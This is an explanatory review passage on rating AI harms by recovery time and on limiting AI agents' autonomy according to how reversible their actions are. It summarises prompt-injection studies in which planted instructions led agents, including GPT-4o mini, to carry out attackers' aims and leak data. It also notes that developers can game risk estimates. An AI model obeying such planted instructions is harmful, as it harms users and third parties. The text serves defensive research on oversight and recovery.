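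The experts did not estimate recovery times. They rated how vulnerable different groups and industries are, but the study defined a group's vulnerability as its exposure to AI and how badly it would be harmed. A hospital with good backups and one without could therefore get the same rating. A future survey could fix this by asking experts to divide another 100 points among recovery times of hours, days, months, years and never.

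### A threshold for irreversible harm

Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, cares most about the line between harm that people can repair and harm that they can't. The paper proposes a "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline", where "baseline" means a threshold and not the victim's earlier condition. This is one author's proposal. It would send each kind of harm to a different kind of response:

- Repairable harm from a product would go through the usual remedies.
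- Irreversible but local harm would fall under strict liability, so the responsible company would pay even if it had not been careless.
- Irreversible harm that spreads through society would require precautions in the design of the system, such as human oversight and records of where content came from.
- Job losses from AI that works as intended would be a matter for economic policy.

Harms in the same recovery-time tier can need different remedies. For example, the "never" band covers both a teacher whose reputation never recovers from an AI-generated lie and a region that never recovers its water.

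Duseja calls a harm effectively irreversible if restoring "functional equivalence" is not feasible within "governance-relevant time horizons". This definition is weak because it leaves the length of the horizon unspecified. A ten-year loss of clean water would count as irreversible with a five-year horizon but not with a twenty-year one. Anyone applying the threshold would have to choose a number, as the illustrative scheme does with 30 years.

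### Can developers game the estimates?

A developer that wants a lower tier could choose an easier baseline, describe a milder scenario or move one percentage point of probability from "never" to "years". Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most advanced systems, which also carry the most risk. They think outside auditors and government rules would help but not solve the problem, partly because companies can gain influence over the people meant to check them.

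Written records make tier assignments harder to game. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to document their evidence, their assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. An outsider could then see that the water system's tier depends on one percentage point.

A little evidence suggests that reviewers notice bad numbers. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. But this was only one expert, in a field with plenty of data, and a recovery estimate for an unprecedented harm would be harder to challenge. Regulators could also compare estimates with real recoveries and impose wider buffers on companies that had been too optimistic, although they might have to wait years for the evidence.

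### Should good emergency services lower a tier?

If tiers depend on how quickly people recover, a good emergency service could lower the tier of a dangerous system. The public would pay for the service, while the developer would benefit from the lower tier and have less reason to make the system safe, a problem economists call moral hazard. The tier would also become too low as soon as a government cut the service.

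In the US, FEMA gives a dam its highest hazard class if a failure would probably kill at least one person. It does not take evacuation or other emergency action into account, because it holds that emergency procedures should not replace good design, construction and maintenance. It also wants the class reviewed at least every five years, since people may have built homes downstream. Under the British scheme for chemical sites, clean-up likewise does not affect the level assigned to an accident.

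Outside help is harder to ignore when grading recovery from AI harm, because a database, unlike a river, can't recover by itself. A workable rule might be to assume that the owner's usual staff will make repairs, and to exclude help from anyone else. In the water scenario, the 10 per cent who recover within days depend on an emergency pipeline from a neighbouring region. Without it, they might wait years, which would move the median from months to years and the total from 7 to 8, still within Tier 2. A developer that paid for the pipeline could get credit for it later, when showing that the remaining risk was acceptable.

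### Rich and poor regions

A rich region might replace a ruined water supply within eight months, while a poor one might take twelve years. Even if the same AI system were equally likely to fail in both regions and affected the same number of people in each, it would then score one point higher in the poor region, which can be enough to move it up a tier.

An average over all users could hide the slower region. Suppose a system serves 10 million people, and 96 per cent of them live in places that would recover within weeks. The other 400,000 would need years. Both the median and the 95th percentile would be in weeks, so neither would show the risk to those 400,000 people. Surveying experts might not correct this, because 79 per cent of the Delphi panellists whose region is known came from Europe or North America, and these panellists may know less about repairs in poorer countries.

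The safest solution is to work out the tier for each region separately and apply the highest one everywhere. But one region that recovers slowly could then keep a useful system out of all the others. If each region had its own tier instead, people in the poorest regions might wait longest for systems that could help them, such as one that finds leaks in water pipes.

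## Limiting what AI agents may do by how fast errors can be undone

A risk tier covers a whole AI system, but an agent may take hundreds of actions an hour, some much easier to reverse than others. Limits on an agent's autonomy can therefore vary by action, so that it may edit a draft alone but must ask before paying an invoice. Most proposed limits depend only on whether an action is reversible. If they also depended on how long the reversal would take, they would restrict how fast an agent may work unsupervised as well as what it may do.

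### Undoing, compensating and restoring from a copy

Suppose an office agent wrongly changes a line in a contract, pays a supplier $4,000 and emails a customer. Someone can change the line back, and if nobody has read the contract in the meantime, no harm remains. Restoring the file from an earlier copy works even if nobody knows which line the agent changed, but it discards everything colleagues have written since that copy was saved.

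The payment needs compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one. The supplier can refund the $4,000, perhaps minus a fee, but the company is without the money until then. The email is the hardest to repair. A correction may be enough if the agent gave the wrong opening hours, but not if it revealed another customer's illness.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes by how fully they can be undone. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible actions can be undone exactly, compensable ones have only an acceptable remedy, and irreversible ones have no remedy or only an impractical one. The idea comes from databases, where a 1987 pattern called a "saga" splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If the job fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the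 completed steps in reverse order.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this pattern to agents. Its software logs each use of a tool and, after an error, looks for the matching compensating action. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is risky, since a tool that posts letters may lack a compensating action because posting a letter can't be undone. *Can You Undo It?* more safely treats an unrecognised action as irreversible.

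### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* suggests a policy for each of its five classes. Some of the examples below are invented.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
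| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing somebody's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Sending confidential data to an outsider | Never act alone |

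By default, the software asks before any action in R2 to R4, which is simpler than these policies. The agent's existing permissions govern actions in R0 and R1.

An action counts as R1 only if it meets three conditions. Somebody must have saved the complete earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The third condition is why intentionally sending something to an outsider counts as R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

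The classes do not measure recovery time. A ten-second restoration and a two-day one can both be R1, while a mistake that an administrator could fix with a five-minute phone call is R3 because it needs another person. The classes do not measure severity either. A pharmacist can correct a wrong dose in a patient's record within seconds, but a nurse may already have given the drug.

### Testing the labels

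Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 real tools with help from AI. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4, but only 31 in R1 and 18 in R2. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels and gave 148 ratings, mostly by approving ones that an AI had suggested. Of these, 75 matched the original label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The review included all 31 R1 tools, and only one of them kept that rating. This suggests that people easily overestimate how reversible an action is, though the review was not an independent check.

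In one set of recovery experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then made a further change. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. Merging the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

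A database test had a similar result. The agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and deleting the table destroyed the new row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have shown a perfect recovery.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the browser. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. Labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible for all browsers would therefore be wrong for some users.

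The paper also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when the software would have asked for approval. Some runs included an attack, in which an outsider put instructions in text that the agent read. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of the runs where the attack succeeded. The software would have asked before all 29, compared with 18 under a simpler rule of asking before any change. It would have asked in the 11 extra cases only because it treats web browsing as a possible way for data to leak out, rather than as ordinary reading.

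These figures show where the software would have paused, but that is only part of an autonomy limit. Nobody saw the requests, so the replay can't show whether people would have refused them.

### Grading harmful actions

Owiredu-Ashley's scale grades an agent's actions after they happen, by whether they were reversible, whether they reached anyone else, and whether they gave someone new access or powers.

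| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affected only the user |
| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | Affected another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | Expanded someone's access or powers |
| L6 | Completed a series of harmful actions of increasing severity |

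Reversibility matters only for choosing between L2 and L3. Permanently deleting a user's only copy of a thesis is L3, while a harmful calendar invitation to an outsider is L4, even if the user can cancel it. This ranking would be a poor guide to recovery time, though it makes some sense in a study of attacks, where reaching an outsider is often the attacker's aim.

Owiredu-Ashley tested the scale on 410 episodes in which four models encountered hidden instructions while handling email, calendars and files. Three never completed a harmful action. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, did what the attacker wanted in 48 per cent of its 50 undefended episodes in the main test. A defence that marks off untrusted text lowered this to 40 per cent, but the number of episodes at the two highest severity levels rose from one to three. These numbers are too small to show that the defence made severe outcomes more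 likely, but they show that a lower attack success rate does not always mean fewer severe outcomes.

In a separate test of the same model, another defence cut the measured success rate from 40 per cent to zero, but in one of 55 episodes information still reached an outsider in a way the benchmark did not count.

Three newer models also graded 188 of the episodes from a plain description of what the agent had done. Their grades agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) but were too low for the few cases at L6. Most of the agreement was on what happened and to whom, so it does not show that models' estimates of how long recovery would take could also agree.

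The three schemes can disagree about the same action. Applying their definitions to the office agent gives roughly these results, if all three actions are harmful:

| Action | *Revisable by Design* | *Can You Undo It?* | Action-graded scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a private file that has a saved copy | Reversible | R1 | L2 |
| Makes a payment that the supplier will refund for a fee | Compensable | R2 | L4 |
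| Sends a message to a customer | Compensable, by sending a correction | R4 | L4 |

The main dispute is over whether a message sent to an outsider can be undone. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the user finds the final result acceptable, whereas *Can You Undo It?* asks whether the outsider can be returned to not knowing what the message said. The second test is better for grading harm to other people, but it would require approval for every routine reply to a customer.

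### What makes an agent easy to correct

Zhai and colleagues argue that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". An agent that has already taken an irreversible step, such as sending an email, may be unable to follow a new instruction, and better planning can't undo that step. The remedy is to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation option, or to leave the irreversible steps until last.

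One measure of a task's reversibility is the share of available tools whose actions either change nothing or have an exact opposite. This is easy to calculate in advance, but it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine reversible tools and one that sends payments scores 90 per cent, even if most of its actions are payments.

In tests of this approach, agents planned events, arranged travel or published reports with simulated tools, and their instructions changed partway through. The method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and that no other action can exactly undo. It then reverses or compensates for the work from that point on and makes a new plan. The alternative was to compensate for everything and start again.

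In the main experiment, which had 1,008 runs across all the methods tested, a language model rated the quality of the two approaches' work similarly, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. Starting again wasted 11.4 completed steps per run, about 14.6 times as many as the selective method's 0.78. However, the selective method used about 17 per cent more tokens (the units of text a model processes), so recovery may not cost less even when fewer steps are wasted. The researchers did not measure how long recovery took.

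### How rare recovery mechanisms are

Research on agents has concentrated on getting them to act and remember. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. Retrieving stored information featured in 269 works, and rollback in only 27. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what it cost. According to the survey, engineers already have suitable measures, such as recovery time objectives, but research on agent memory has not adopted them.

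The figure of 27 is approximate. In a check on part of the collection, two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as covering rollback. The count also combines three abilities: correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues say the last is the rarest, and it also matters most to victims. The researchers deliberately searched for work on rollback, so the shortage is unlikely to result from searching only mainstream research on memory.

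Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar gap in 63 public documents, mostly research papers. Of these, 40 clearly described the tools agents could use, but only 2 clearly described a way to recover from an agent's effects, and another 38 described one partly. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. One person did most of the coding, and companies may have recovery systems they don't describe in public.

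Tests of recovery can also mislead by counting tasks the agent couldn't do even without a fault. *UndoBench* (2026) separates an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task. Suppose an agent normally completes 50 of 100 tasks, and after a deliberate fault it completes 40 of those 50 and none of the others. Its raw recovery rate is 40 per cent, but it recovers in 80 per cent of the tasks it can normally do.

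Several existing systems reverse agents' actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes one that writes compensating actions when it plans a task, and another with an "undo agent" that records the other agents' actions. The paper criticises both because people can inspect the rollback only after it has run. An autonomy limit based on recovery time would require someone to know the recovery plan before the agent acts.

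### Choosing where to restart

A recovery can also begin from the wrong copy. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that saves an approved document and later saves an edit that fails a check. If the agent then crashes, restoring the newest copy brings back the rejected edit, while starting from scratch throws away approved work. Their design looks for a copy the rules still allow and an action they permit from there. If it can't find both, it stops and leaves the decision to a person.

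Stopping matters most when the agent may already have affected the outside world. For example, if a payment request times out, the bank may or may not have sent the money, so retrying from an intact copy could pay the supplier twice.

Zhang and Liu first tested four scripted cases in which the newest copy was not allowed. Their design chose the right copy in all four, and a system that always restored the newest copy was wrong every time. With 20 documents written by a language model, their design was right in all 20 cases and the other system in none. But both systems produced an acceptable final document in every case because later edits repaired the bad starting point, so a test of the final document alone would have missed the error.

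In another experiment, the agent failed at its eighth step. Starting again meant repeating 8 actions, while restoring a copy meant repeating only 1. The simpler system did just as well here because the newest copy was also an allowed one. In a final test of whether to continue or stop, the design was right in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24.

The perfect scores show only that the software followed its rules, because the researchers supplied the rules and built the test cases themselves. The results don't show whether anyone could write good rules for a real office. The researchers also counted repeated actions rather than hours, and one repeated action might take a second or a day.

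### From a repair limit to a speed limit

Time to recovery can limit an agent's autonomy even when every action is reversible. Suppose a fault makes an agent enter 600 wrong edits an hour in a customer database. Nobody notices for 5 hours, and staff can then repair 100 edits an hour. If r is the rate of wrong edits, d the detection delay and m the rate of repair, then

repair time = r × d / m

The agent makes 3,000 wrong edits, which take 30 hours to repair. If the company wants repairs to take no more than L hours, the highest acceptable rate is

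r = m × L / d

With an 8-hour limit, that is 100 × 8 / 5, or 160 edits an hour, so the company could cap the agent at that rate unless a human approves more. This assumes that somebody stops the agent as soon as they notice the fault, and that in the worst case all its edits are wrong.

The 8 hours here cover only the repair. Time to recovery also includes the 5 hours before anyone noticed, for a total of 13. If everything has to be back to normal within 8 hours of the first wrong edit, only 3 hours remain for repairs, and the cap falls to 60 edits an hour.

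| Detection delay | Cap if repairs may take 8 hours | Cap if full recovery may take 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,600 edits an hour | 1,500 edits an hour |
| 1 hour | 800 | 700 |
| 2 hours | 400 | 300 |
| 5 hours | 160 | 60 |
| 8 hours | 100 | 0 |

Faster detection allows much more autonomy. A company that cut the delay in detecting errors from 5 hours to 1 could let its agent work five times as fast, or nearly twelve times as fast under the stricter limit, without hiring more people to make repairs.

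Limiting how much work an agent does between checks may be more practical than limiting its speed. Staff can repair 800 edits in 8 hours, so the agent could work at full speed and pause for a check after every 800 edits, which would take 80 minutes at 600 edits an hour. This method depends less on guessing how long a fault will go unnoticed, although the check still has to find it.

The delay in noticing errors is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip. If an agent made 160 wrong edits an hour for 72 days, staff would need about 115 days of round-the-clock work to repair them. The repair rate is also uncertain, since staff may be ill or the later cases may be harder than the first ones.

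A speed limit also doesn't prevent a single very damaging action. In the AWS case, one destructive change reportedly caused a 13-hour outage. But a rollback like the one that worked for Replit's customer can undo thousands of changes at once, so the number of changes hardly affects the repair time. The formula suits errors that people have to fix one by one, and an agent that can make large deletions needs a separate limit on those.

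### Effects outside the database

Suppose an agent puts wrong addresses on 200 orders, and staff correct them all in the database in two hours. By then the warehouse has sent the parcels, and the customers wait two weeks for replacements. A cap on the agent's actions calculated from the database's repair time would therefore be far too high.

Shi and DiFranzo describe the same problem in office software. An agent may act in several systems under one login, and one system may offer an undo button after another has sent a message. Undoing the agent's change to a shared code repository does not withdraw a notification or release that the change triggered. The people affected may not know that an agent was involved.

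Errors can also spread within the agent's own work. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that if an agent makes an unchecked assumption at its second step, the later steps build on it. Undoing only the second step leaves those later steps in place.

One remedy is to delay the outside effects of an agent's actions until a check is likely to have caught any error. If the company waited 5 hours before sending addresses to the warehouse, an error that staff noticed and corrected within that time would never reach a customer. But every correct order would also leave 5 hours later.

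### Small changes that add up

Classifying actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up. Each of the 3,000 wrong edits could be R1, so the default in *Can You Undo It?* would not require approval for any of them. The action-graded scale has the same gap because it records the worst thing an agent did, so one wrong reversible edit and 3,000 of them can both score L2.

Slow drift is harder to notice than a burst of errors. Suppose an agent lowers a shop's stock targets by 2 per cent every night. The manager can reverse any one change with a click, but after 35 nights the targets have halved. Restoring the old targets still takes only a minute, but suppliers may need weeks to refill the shelves. A limit on the total change since a person last reviewed the targets would catch this drift, but a limit on each night's change would not.

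### Approval fatigue and the cost of delay

Asking a human before every action may not catch more errors, because the human may stop paying attention. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend asking just before an action if it has serious consequences, is hard to reverse or affects people other than the user, or if uncertainty is high.

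Sorting actions into classes does not by itself reduce the number of requests. In the replay for *Can You Undo It?*, the software would have asked 1,904 times in 1,209 runs without an attack, slightly more than the 1,895 times under the simpler rule. Of the 770 such runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Asking only before high-severity actions would have cut the requests to 1,087 but caught only 9 of the 29 harmful actions.

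Approving every edit by the database agent is impractical, because it makes 600 edits an hour and a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each would need 5 hours to check them. Checking a random sample of 50 from each batch of 800 would take 25 minutes. If 5 per cent of the edits were wrong, the sample would include at least one error 92 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were wrong, the chance would fall to 39 per cent, but staff could repair those 8 errors in about 5 minutes. Sampling is therefore most likely to detect errors in the batches that would take longest to repair, though missed errors could still accumulate over many batches.

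Approval also costs time. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that a reviewer would catch the error, H the harm prevented by catching it, and c the cost of the review and the delay. Asking is worthwhile if

p × q × H > c

Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's actions are wrong, a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, and each review costs $15. Reviewing a payment that could lose $5,000 prevents an average loss of $40, so it is worth doing. Reviewing a file edit that would cost $50 to put right prevents an average loss of only 40 cents, so it is not worth doing. Tired reviewers catch fewer errors, so each extra review request can make the others less useful.

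*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that builds, defends and tests software, calls reversibility the most important criterion for how much to automate. It defines reversibility as whether an action can be undone and how quickly. The paper also compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the decision has to be made before that person could finish the review, people cannot approve each action, and the choice is between letting the system act and not automating the task.

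How quickly an action can be undone can change whether an agent should need approval for it. Suppose a security agent finds signs that a thief is using an employee's account. Blocking the account would change somebody's access, so *Can You Undo It?* would class the action as R3 and require approval. If the agent blocks the account by mistake, the employee loses perhaps ten minutes while the help desk restores it. But if the agent is right and waits an hour for approval, the thief may copy the customer database, which nobody can reverse. A rule based on recovery time would probably let the agent block the account at once and tell a human afterwards.
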